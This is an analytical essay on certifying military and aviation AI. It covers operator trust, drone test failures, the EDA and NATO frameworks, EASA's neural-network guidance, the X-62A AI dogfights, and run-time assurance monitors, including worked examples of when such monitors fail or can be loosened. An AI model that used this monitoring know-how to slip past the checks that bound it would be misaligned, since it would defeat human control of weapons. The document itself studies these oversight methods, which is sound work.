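Greater acceptance can even make a system more dangerous. Helsing's main pledge is to keep a human in or on the loop, but it acknowledges that people's ability to scrutinise AI depends on their workload and fatigue, the design of the interface, and the "perceived reliability of the AI". Suppose a recogniser marks 1% of civilian vehicles as military, and a wary operator catches nine out of ten of these errors. The operator then misses the error for one civilian vehicle in a thousand. If the manufacturer halves the recogniser's error rate, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only half of the errors, the number missed rises to 2.5 in a thousand.

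A commander who sees only that the recogniser has improved and the operator is content might conclude that the operator is no longer needed. Trust as a condition could justify removing the operator if the tests covered the recogniser working alone, but trust as acceptance can't, because the operator's contentment may only mean that he has stopped looking.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

Anduril has received the most public scrutiny. Two of its Altius drones crashed during tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running its Lattice software automatically went idle because they weren't following instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A Ghost X reconnaissance drone crashed during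 Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor fault that it had since fixed, but an Army major said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold, DroneXL (2025) reported.

Software for commanders has had problems too. In October, Reuters (2025) reported that an Army memo called a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir "very high risk". Palantir is the data-analysis company behind the Maven targeting system.

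In Ukraine, American drones have struggled mainly with Russian jamming. Foreign interest in Altius continued after the SBU's decision, and Britain announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send more of the drones to Ukraine's navy. But Ukraine has relied overwhelmingly on its own industry. According to a Ukrainian minister cited by DroneXL, 96% of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. That share reflects price and supply as well as quality, so it is weak evidence of how well American drones work.

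In a reply quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril accused the press of picking out a handful of failures, but admitted that "we do fail … a lot". It said that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year. When a launch tube recoiled dangerously, engineers fixed the software and the Altius flew two days later. Thirteen Army units flew Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and in an exercise one brigade with the drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without it. Anduril concedes that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war in Ukraine, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. It says it then redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian advice, and that the new version passed the US government's electronic warfare tests. According to RazomUA, Anduril also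 says its drones have struck many Russian targets.

Much of this is fair. Tests are supposed to reveal faults, and a company whose tests never failed would probably be testing too gently. The idle boats are arguably a partial success, because a fail-safe stopped them after the software went wrong. But neither side provides enough data to calculate a failure rate, since the press reports omit the number of tests and Anduril gives its tests and flight hours but not its failures. The 300% claim is also hard to interpret without knowing what the exercise measured.

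These incidents concern launching, flying, communicating and following instructions. None involved a recogniser choosing the wrong target, so they are weak evidence about target recognition, the function that matters most for autonomy. Anduril's defence is that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late, but this is also weak evidence about target recognition. A cheap drone that reaches its target 85% of the time could be an excellent weapon, but a recogniser with 85% accuracy on civilian vehicles would mistake about one in seven of them for targets.

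The failures in Ukraine also make autonomy more attractive. If soldiers distrust a drone because it loses its radio link, the obvious remedy is a drone that doesn't need one. Helsing advertises HX-2 as immune to electronic warfare for this reason, and Carlson gives jamming as the main reason for Shield AI's work. A drone that keeps working without a radio link is more reliable, but its operator can't stop it once the link is lost.

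### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on military equipment, published a long white paper called *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. It lists sixteen authors, who worked mostly as volunteers. Ten were from companies, including Thales, Airbus and the missile manufacturer MBDA, three from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the agency. EU defence ministries approved the paper, but it does not bind any country, and the agency describes it as "food for thought".

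The proposed taxonomy divides the subject into three domains. The technical domain includes data quality and robustness, for which civilian standards already exist. The operational domain covers a system's surroundings, including terrain, weather, enemy forces and civilians. The military domain adds doctrine, rules of engagement and criticality, which depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do.

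The paper lists 45 properties for judging the risks of a particular system. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, explainability and reliability, but others, such as energy efficiency and European sovereignty, have little to do with whether a weapon hits the right target. An annex from the European Defence Agency suggests ways to measure the properties, such as introducing errors and simulating attacks to see how much performance drops. The list sets no minimum score for any property.

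Autonomy and controllability are both among the 45, and controllability includes "meaningful human control". A munition that works without a link does well on autonomy and badly on controllability, and the list does not show how to weigh one against the other. The hazard given for autonomy is that a system might act outside the decision-making scope assigned to it. This does not address the risk that the scope itself is too broad. A munition ordered to search a district for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle would be within its scope throughout.

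The white paper also contains 18 human-factors requirements and ten ethical recommendations. Developers should define who does what at every level of autonomy, and the display should always show who is in control. Developers should also plan for times when the main backup is a person who is tired, bored or cut off by a failed link. These requirements address Helsing's worry about inattentive operators better than just promising to keep a human in the loop. The ethical recommendations include following the Geneva Convention, supporting human decisions and appointing a certified "Value Lead" to oversee each design.

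The authors complain that about 80 existing papers on AI ethics offer abstract lists of qualities, leave out military concerns such as proportionality, and don't explain how to build the qualities into a system. They also warn that a trustworthy system is not necessarily ethical, because it may reliably do something wrong. This matters for weapons because even perfect evidence that a munition finds armoured vehicles would not show that it should choose which ones to attack.

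The white paper accepts that autonomous systems without a human in the loop may be "preferred or necessary" when time is short or human intervention is impractical or riskier, provided they have strict ethical guidelines and fail-safes. A missile defence system clearly fits this description. An army could also argue that jamming makes human intervention impractical for almost any strike drone near the front.

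The authors expect autonomy to increase and want assurance methods that can keep up. In one example, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missiles with vegetation overnight, and a fighter aircraft's recognition system stops detecting them. Engineers would have to retrain the system before the next day's mission, with no time to repeat the full approval process. The authors want certifying authorities to help develop a faster procedure that balances safety against "war aims". Elsewhere they call painting tanks pink to fool AI a "very remote concern" while machines still lack basic abilities, which fits poorly with their own example and with the camouflage at the Ukrainian front.

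They also expect run-time assurance to cover much of what testing before use no longer can. One research priority is "trusted dynamic delegation of authority", which would establish when a machine may make decisions, or extend the conditions in which it operates, without direct human intervention. Run-time assurance limits a munition's autonomy if a monitor keeps it inside a fixed area, but would increase that autonomy if the monitor decided when the munition could leave.

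### NATO's planned certification standard

NATO has had six principles for the responsible use of military AI since 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability comes closest to limiting autonomy. Like the Pentagon's "governable" principle, it calls for a way to switch the system off but doesn't require a person to choose each target.

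The alliance planned to make these principles checkable. In October 2022 its defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to develop a certification standard, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. NATO (2023) announced that the board began work in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year. The standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions show that new AI projects complied with international law and the alliance's values.

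No such standard appears to be public almost three years after the deadline. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO said it still needed to "strengthen its understanding" of the available testers and certification bodies, which suggests the work was harder than the original timetable allowed for. A later NATO presentation lists the alliance's milestones in new technology from 2021 to 2024, including the creation of the board, but no certification standard. The board may have finished a version for internal use, or turned to the toolkits it was also producing.

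The standard would probably have placed few limits on weapons in any case. In its summary of the board's role, NATO says its own bodies will comply with the standard "once issued", and project owners will assess their own work against the principles until then. Member countries, which own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, "may choose" to use the board's toolkits. A national army would therefore not have needed a certificate from the board to field a munition that chose its own targets.

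## Certifying neural networks in civil aircraft

NATO has not published its certification standard for military AI, but civil authorities have certified aircraft software since the early 1980s. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has approved the design, including its software. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Neither agency builds or buys the aircraft, and both can refuse a certificate. "Certified" therefore has its most demanding meaning in civil aviation, where authorities do not yet accept neural networks for the most critical functions.

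### How authorities certify conventional software

Engineers first ask what the worst result of a failure would be. On a large aeroplane, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flying. American and European guidance derives this figure from old accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so these accidents happened about once in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate of one in ten million hours equally among them.

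Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing can confirm such a rate for software. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, therefore sets no failure rate for a program. It tells engineers how carefully to write and check the program, depending on how severe a failure would be:

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate on a large aeroplane | Code that the tests must exercise |
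|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours | Every statement and decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | 1 in 10 million hours | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 hours | Every statement |
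| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours | No minimum |
| E | None | No limit | DO-178C sets no requirements |

At the higher levels, engineers must trace every requirement to specific code and all code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the program's structure those tests exercise. If the tests don't reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no requirement.

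Suppose a program warns the pilot if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. The three conditions have eight combinations. At level A, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes only four of them. The warning sounds with the gear up, the aircraft below 500 feet and the flaps in. Lowering the gear stops it, and so does climbing above 500 feet with the gear still up. Setting the flaps for landing at that height starts it again.

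This method is good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but much worse at finding bad requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A British project team might likewise rely on an attentive operator as a safeguard when it rates the risk of a target-recognition aid.

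### Why a neural network does not fit

Engineers can't trace requirements to code in a neural network that finds runways, because each of the network's values affects the result for almost every image and none can be matched to a particular requirement. The same is true of a munition's target recogniser.

Engineers also learn very little from measuring how much of the code their tests run. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a handful of photographs can run the whole program while giving almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next one. Testing every input is impossible too, because the number of possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits.

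SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI.

### Levels of AI by human role

EASA set out its answer in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. It keeps the scale of severity and adds a scale based on what the human does. The last column of this table applies EASA's levels to a loitering munition, which EASA itself does not do:

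| AI level | Human role | Aviation example | Comparable function in a munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Decides and acts, with better information | Marking a runway on a display | Drawing boxes around likely armoured vehicles |
| 1B | Decides and acts, with suggestions | Suggesting a radio frequency | Proposing a vehicle to attack |
| 2A | Directs the AI and can override it | Steering around obstacles while taxiing | Diving on a vehicle that the operator marked |
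| 2B | Oversees the AI's own decisions and can override them | Identifying and managing a radio failure | Choosing and attacking a vehicle while the operator watches |
| 3A | Monitors from a distance | None given | Choosing and attacking, with a remote operator on call |
| 3B | None | None given | Searching and attacking without a radio link |

The US line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would fall between EASA's levels 2A and 2B. EASA's scale separates several kinds of weapon that the US directive puts in one class, but its levels don't account for how long a system runs or over what area.

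For the network, EASA replaces part of the old method with "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the network performs well enough on data it has never seen, and that small changes or bad conditions do not disrupt it. The evidence concerns the training data and the finished network's behaviour more than its code. The process is W-shaped, with two V-shaped stages. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first covers design and validation, and the second covers implementing the network and verifying it on the computer that will run it in flight.

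### What the rules still leave out

EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI Levels 1 and 2. Under it, the agency will at first accept learned components only at assurance level C or below, so a network can't perform a function whose software has to meet level A or B. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, is allowed up to level C, but unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, is allowed only up to level D. The guidance leaves reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to a later issue.

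EASA (2026) released a draft of that issue in June. It adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, and Level 3. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) still called the issue "proposed" in a September conference paper.

Neither issue is binding. EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover Levels 1 and 2, and a further proposal, planned for 2026, is to fit them into the regulations for each part of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the rules would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would not let a safety-related system keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain it on the ground and take the new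 version through a controlled change process.

The SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. It builds on DO-178C, and its supporters expect authorities to accept it as a way to comply with the new rules. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026, and lists a separate report, scheduled for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

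Higher levels of autonomy may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B in 2050. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would give AI no operational authority in safety-critical settings at the technology's present maturity. It also wants authorities to hold AI to the same standards as any other system and to reject "black boxes". Taken literally, rejecting black boxes would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed, but the pilots are right that authorities shouldn't accept weaker evidence for a system because it is called AI.

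The present limits are provisional, though. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the June draft, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for AI shown to make flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. At Level 3, the draft would also allow "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. Even in civil aviation, then, good evidence of safety could justify giving a machine more authority.

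### A landing aid from operating conditions to approval

EASA tried out its guidance on a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, a neural network finds the corners of the runway, and conventional software calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

The developers began by specifying the operating conditions, which were light aircraft, hard runways, daylight and clear weather. They also listed the altitudes, distances, approach angles and sideways deviations to cover, along with the brightness and contrast of the image. They could then check their data against these specifications. If they had no images of low approaches in the late afternoon, they could collect some or exclude those approaches.

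The developers next classified the aid by the human's role. It is Level 1A because it shows guidance on a display and the pilot flies. If they connected it to the autopilot, they would have to classify it again, probably at Level 2 or higher, and consider more severe failures, even if the network stayed the same. The network's autonomy, like that of a munition's target recogniser, depends on where its output goes.

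Even if the aid only displays information, it could contribute to a hazardous failure. On an airliner, such a failure would ordinarily require level B, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at that level. The looser rules for the lightest aircraft can allow level C for a failure of the same severity, so the same network might be acceptable in a four-seater but not in an airliner.

People marked the four runway corners in every training image, and others checked samples of their work. The developers kept some runways out of the training data, because a network tested only on runways it was trained on might have memorised them. A separate group prepared the test images and did not label them until the test phase, so that nobody could tune the network to them.

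EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how often the network will err on new images. Developers can calculate one from test results. If the network errs on a fraction *e* of *n* independent test images, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below *e* + √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 images and a measured error rate of 0.5%, the bound is about 1.7%. They can also derive a bound from the network's complexity, but for large networks it often exceeds 100% and is useless. Daedalean's approach combined the two methods.

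An error rate of 1.7% per image would be intolerable if each error misled the pilot. But the camera takes many images during an approach, and a conventional filter combines them, so one misplaced corner need not affect the guidance. The filter helps much less when the cause of an error persists, such as when a shadow hides the same corner throughout the approach. The bound holds only if the aid meets the same mix of conditions in service as in the tests.

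For explainability, the developers examined which parts of an image most affected the result. This can reveal that a network relies on a building beside the runway, which would make it fail elsewhere. As a simpler explanation, the pilot sees an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked. The pilot can check at a glance whether the marks lie on the real corners, and if they do, the guidance should be accurate.

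In service, the aid switches off its guidance if an image looks unlike the training data or the network's output is too uncertain. It also records its results so that engineers can compare them with satellite positioning and the airport's radio landing system.

A manufacturer seeking approval would agree special conditions with EASA for its project, since no general rules are in force. According to EASA's 2023 AI roadmap, certification projects were already using the agency's concept papers in this way. The Daedalean trial stopped well short of a certificate. The developers did not write complete requirements, and they flew the network on uncertified commercial hardware.

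### What carries over to weapons

Civil certificates do not cover military aircraft on military missions. Armed forces have their own airworthiness authorities, which in the United States belong to the individual services. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a fire on a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people aboard in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. He recommended an independent regulator because reviewers who want a safety case to succeed may overlook its flaws.

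These authorities judge whether an aircraft can fly safely. The US services' airworthiness handbook defines airworthiness as an aircraft's ability to "safely attain, sustain, and terminate flight" within approved limits. Its criteria cover some aspects of weapons, such as whether a bomb separates cleanly from the wing, but not whether the bomb hits the right vehicle. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully call a munition certified even if it mistook tractors for tanks.

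Testers, lawyers and, for some American weapons, senior officials judge a weapon's choice of target. None of them has a public equivalent of aviation's table, which ranks failures by severity and sets a maximum rate for each kind. A government could derive one as aviation did, but it would first have to state how many mistaken attacks it would accept, and few ministers would want to sign such a statement. If a government expected its munitions to meet 10,000 civilian vehicles in a war and would accept one mistaken attack, the highest acceptable error rate would be 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon met that limit would take about 30,000 trials without a mistaken attack.

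EASA's present limits would severely restrict autonomy if a government applied them to targeting. A mistaken attack that kills a farmer is at least as bad as a hazardous failure, which requires level B assurance on an airliner. At least until better evidence existed, a learned recogniser could not choose targets by itself under such a rule, and even a recognition aid might not qualify.

There are good reasons not to copy the rule unchanged. An airliner can still land safely without the landing aid, so refusing to certify the aid does little harm. But an army without the munition may use artillery that kills more civilians, or lose soldiers while it waits. This justifies a different maximum error rate, but not removing the maximum or letting the buyer judge the evidence.

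Many of the methods transfer easily to munitions. Developers can define operating conditions, keep whole locations out of the training data and have a separate group prepare the tests. They can also copy the automatic switch-off, so that the munition breaks off its attack when it is uncertain. But a pilot who loses the landing aid can go around and try again, whereas a munition that breaks off may let a tank escape. That would give commanders a reason to ask for a less cautious setting, and the enemy a reason to make its tanks look as unfamiliar as possible.

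Runways also don't move or hide. A landing aid's developers can check its results against other instruments, but after a strike there may be nobody on the ground to report what the munition hit. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces can adapt many proven civilian methods, but that researchers must first test and harden them against an enemy.

Daedalean's technology is already moving into weapons. The defence company Destinus bought the firm for 180 million Swiss francs and plans to use its AI in seekers for interceptors, cruise missiles and one-way attack drones, according to ASDNews' *Destinus completes acquisition of Daedalean* (2025). Daedalean's engineers have experience of some of the strictest assurance work in civil AI. But their evidence about runways does not apply to a seeker that looks for vehicles, and no airworthiness authority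 will require the same kind of evidence for the seeker's choice of target.

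## AI pilots in the X-62A and in uncrewed combat aircraft

Learned controllers have been flying a US fighter jet since December 2022, although civil authorities do not yet let neural networks control an airliner. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, relied on a pilot in the cockpit and on separate, well-tested software that could take control away from the AI, so they did not first have to show that the controllers were reliable. This method works well for flying, but it can't be extended to the choice of targets.

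### The dogfights over Edwards

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used it to test flight-control software for more than two decades, according to The Air Current.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) began in simulation, where an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in close combat in 2020. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) attributed the result to better aiming and decisions. Many of the ACE agents used reinforcement learning, which EASA's 2024 guidance did not yet cover.

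DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023. During that time the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, sometimes producing a new version within a day.

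The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place that September. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the AI started with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

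Officials would not tell reporters how often the AI won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). They said only that the agents "performed well in general". The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, argued that asking who won missed much of what the tests had achieved. His argument is reasonable if the aim was to test whether an AI could fly a fighter safely, but without the results outsiders cannot judge how well it fights.

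The safety record is encouraging but short. Even if all 21 flights had been independent trials of a single software version, and the safety pilot had never had to step in, they would show with 95% confidence only that intervention would be needed on fewer than about 13% of flights. But the software kept changing, so the flights tested many versions a few times each. The conditions were also easier than in war. As of 2025, the X-62A had no real combat sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested surroundings, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

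More flying would not have solved the problem. Javorsek points out that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver, a figure that comes from the same 3/*n* rule that applies to a munition's target recogniser. The Air Force had one X-62A at the time. He proposes that testers who can't predict what a system will do start by asking whether they can at least bound its behaviour "with physical certainty". If so, they may fly it and calculate the risk from the bounds; otherwise, they have to redesign the system or the test.

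### How run-time assurance works

The usual way to set such bounds is run-time assurance, where the checked monitor can override either a neural network or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce the method, which works as follows:

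1. Engineers write each limit as an inequality about something the aircraft can measure, such as "height must stay above 150 metres".
2. They design a backup controller that is simple enough to check thoroughly. On the F-16 it performs a single manoeuvre, which levels the wings and pulls up.
3. They define the safe states as those from which the backup can keep the aircraft within the limit.
4. Whenever the main controller issues a command, the monitor predicts where the aircraft would be at the next check. If that is a safe state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over.
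5. Once the danger has passed, the main controller gets control back.

A state is safe only if the backup can take over from it and keep the jet within the limit. Suppose an AI is diving a jet at 200 metres per second, the backup needs 350 metres of height to pull out, and the jet must stay above a floor of 150 metres. At 400 metres the jet is above the floor, but pulling out would take it down to 50 metres. At this rate of descent, the jet is safe only above 500 metres.

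If the dive begins at 900 metres and the monitor checks every half second, the jet loses 100 metres between checks:

| Time | Height now | Height at next check | Lowest point if recovery starts then | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 900 m | 800 m | 450 m | Accept the command |
| 0.5 s | 800 m | 700 m | 350 m | Accept |
| 1 s | 700 m | 600 m | 250 m | Accept |
| 1.5 s | 600 m | 500 m | 150 m | Reject and recover now |

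The monitor must take over at 600 metres, after 1.5 seconds, because waiting for another check would bring the jet down to the floor. The jet then bottoms out at 250 metres. With ten checks a second, the monitor could take over at 520 metres and the jet would bottom out at 170, so more frequent checks let the AI fly lower before the monitor takes over.

When engineers were developing the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They counted an intervention as justified only if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment to avoid a crash, a figure based on tests of when pilots would pull up.

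The monitor does not depend on how the AI works, so engineers can replace the AI every day without checking the monitor again, which let the ACE team change so much software. The X-62A's own safeguard dates from the 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, and when the jet approaches one, it disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the team left this system alone while giving the jet to "completely unproven robots", and that every test was therefore "low risk". No safety pilot had to use the switch in the dogfights, but that does not show how often this automatic system stepped in.

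Run-time assurance limits what the AI can do at any moment, but it also greatly increased the AI's autonomy, because without it the Air Force would have needed far more evidence before letting a learned controller fly the jet.

A newer version, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), avoids the sudden switch by mixing the two sets of commands. The aircraft receives (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup's. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe states. In September 2024 the researchers tested this on the X-62A with a human pilot who tried to break the limits, flying towards a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted area. The system completed all 14 test points and kept the jet within the altitude and area limits, although the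 jet briefly exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g.

Fourteen successes alone would show only that the failure rate is probably below 19%. Most of the confidence comes from a mathematical proof that the mixed commands keep the aircraft in the safe states. But the proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, and the excess g-forces arose because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. The same kind of error could be much worse in the dive. If the jet carried heavy missiles and needed 460 metres to pull out instead of 350, a monitor that took over at 600 metres would let it fall to 140 metres, below the floor.

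### Why there is no such boundary for a lawful target

A monitor would be very useful if it let an AI choose targets freely but overrode the AI before it attacked an unlawful one. A backup action is easy to find, since the aircraft can hold its fire until it launches a weapon, but the limit that would trigger it is hard to write.

An aircraft's instruments can measure its height, but they may not be able to detect the facts that determine whether a target is lawful. A lorry is a military objective if it is carrying shells to the front, but not if it is carrying flour to a village. Surrendering soldiers may look much like soldiers who are regrouping. Attacking even a lawful target may be prohibited if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plan, which the aircraft's sensors cannot measure.

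Air combat is simpler because it involves fewer bystanders, but accurate measurements can still lead to the wrong decision. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's radar had tracked the aircraft's height correctly, but the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter.

Engineers could write a rule such as "the recogniser's confidence must exceed 95%", in the same form as a height limit. But the confidence figure comes from the learned component that the monitor is supposed to check, and it can be badly wrong, as it was in the Air Force's experimental missile-finding program. A second, separately trained recogniser would help if it made different mistakes, but it too would be a learned component that nobody could check as thoroughly as the pull-up manoeuvre.

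The monitor also has to predict what happens next. It can use the laws of motion to predict fairly accurately where a jet will be in half a second, but it has no comparable way to predict whether a bus is about to turn into the road beside a tank.

Monitors can enforce simpler limits on weapons, such as confining attacks to a box on the map or a period of time, forbidding attacks on anything flying below a certain speed, or blocking a launch until an operator authorises it. But people decide where to set these limits and whether to keep them. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tried out rules on the X-62A that stop an AI from breaking "user-established operational limits", according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such a monitor would enforce a box of five square kilometres or one the size of a country equally well. F-16 pilots can also reduce their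 collision system's safety margin or turn the system off, and an air force could demand the same option for a monitor on weapons.

### Measuring pilots' trust

The ACE programme also set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a pilot who relies on the AI too much would have to trust it less.

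Questionnaires can record what pilots think about an AI after a flight, but not whether they were watching it during a dangerous turn. Researchers therefore gave the pilot a separate task, such as directing other aircraft, while an autonomous agent flew the dogfight. An eye tracker recorded how often he looked up to check on the agent, and a pilot who rarely looked up presumably trusted it.

In one set of live flights, nine pilots each worked through combat scenarios in this way. The researchers found three promising ways to track a pilot's trust as it changed: how often he switched the autonomy off, how he divided his gaze, and how hard he was working. These measures broadly agreed with the pilots' questionnaire answers, but the researchers had not yet determined whether any pilot trusted the autonomy too much, too little or about right.

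That is the hardest part, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A pilot may stop checking because he has come to trust the AI, or because he is absorbed in his other task. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how reliable the AI is in the situation the pilot faces. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes comparing trust with reliability as the next step for SoarTech, a contractor that had modelled pilots' trust from their actions and physiological data.

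A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, tested a system that helps pilots direct their attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, found that pilots who used it did better on their other tasks, had a lower mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. More trust is a benefit only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. The agents only appeared to control the aircraft, so the experiment could not show whether the pilots' trust now better matched the reliability of a real AI pilot.

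Senior officials' trust matters too, since they decide what to field. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, reports that the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he had seen enough to trust such an AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but said that people would always oversee their use. The flight could reasonably persuade him that the AI handled the jet well, but it could give him little evidence about which aircraft the AI would choose to shoot down.

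### From the X-62A to uncrewed jets

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to send into battle alongside its fighters. They would carry extra missiles and fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). The prototypes are called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

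The Air Force separates the software that keeps these aircraft flying safely from the mission software, which determines where they go and what they do there. The manufacturers provide the flight software. Collins Aerospace supplied mission software for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI, an ACE contractor, supplied it for the YFQ-44A. The two kinds of software communicate through a standard interface, so the Air Force can replace one company's mission software with another's.

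In July, DARPA (2026) described a similar separation on ordinary F-16s. Under a programme called VENOM, engineers added a kit that lets an AI operate the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can switch between human and AI control in flight. An uncrewed jet has no pilot to take over, so it relies more on its monitors and backup controllers.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to do this with a monitor at each level of an uncrewed aircraft's software. The lowest monitor keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks steering commands, the third checks that the route is safe, and the highest checks task assignments. Limits are easier to write at the lower levels because they concern physical quantities. A limit on targets would belong at the highest level, where engineers have the least to measure.

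Separating the software lets the Air Force update tactics quickly without repeating all the work that shows the aircraft is safe to fly. The evidence about safe flight also remains valid if new mission software lets the aircraft choose its own targets, so an airworthiness authority could approve the aircraft once and have no reason to object when its autonomy in combat increased.

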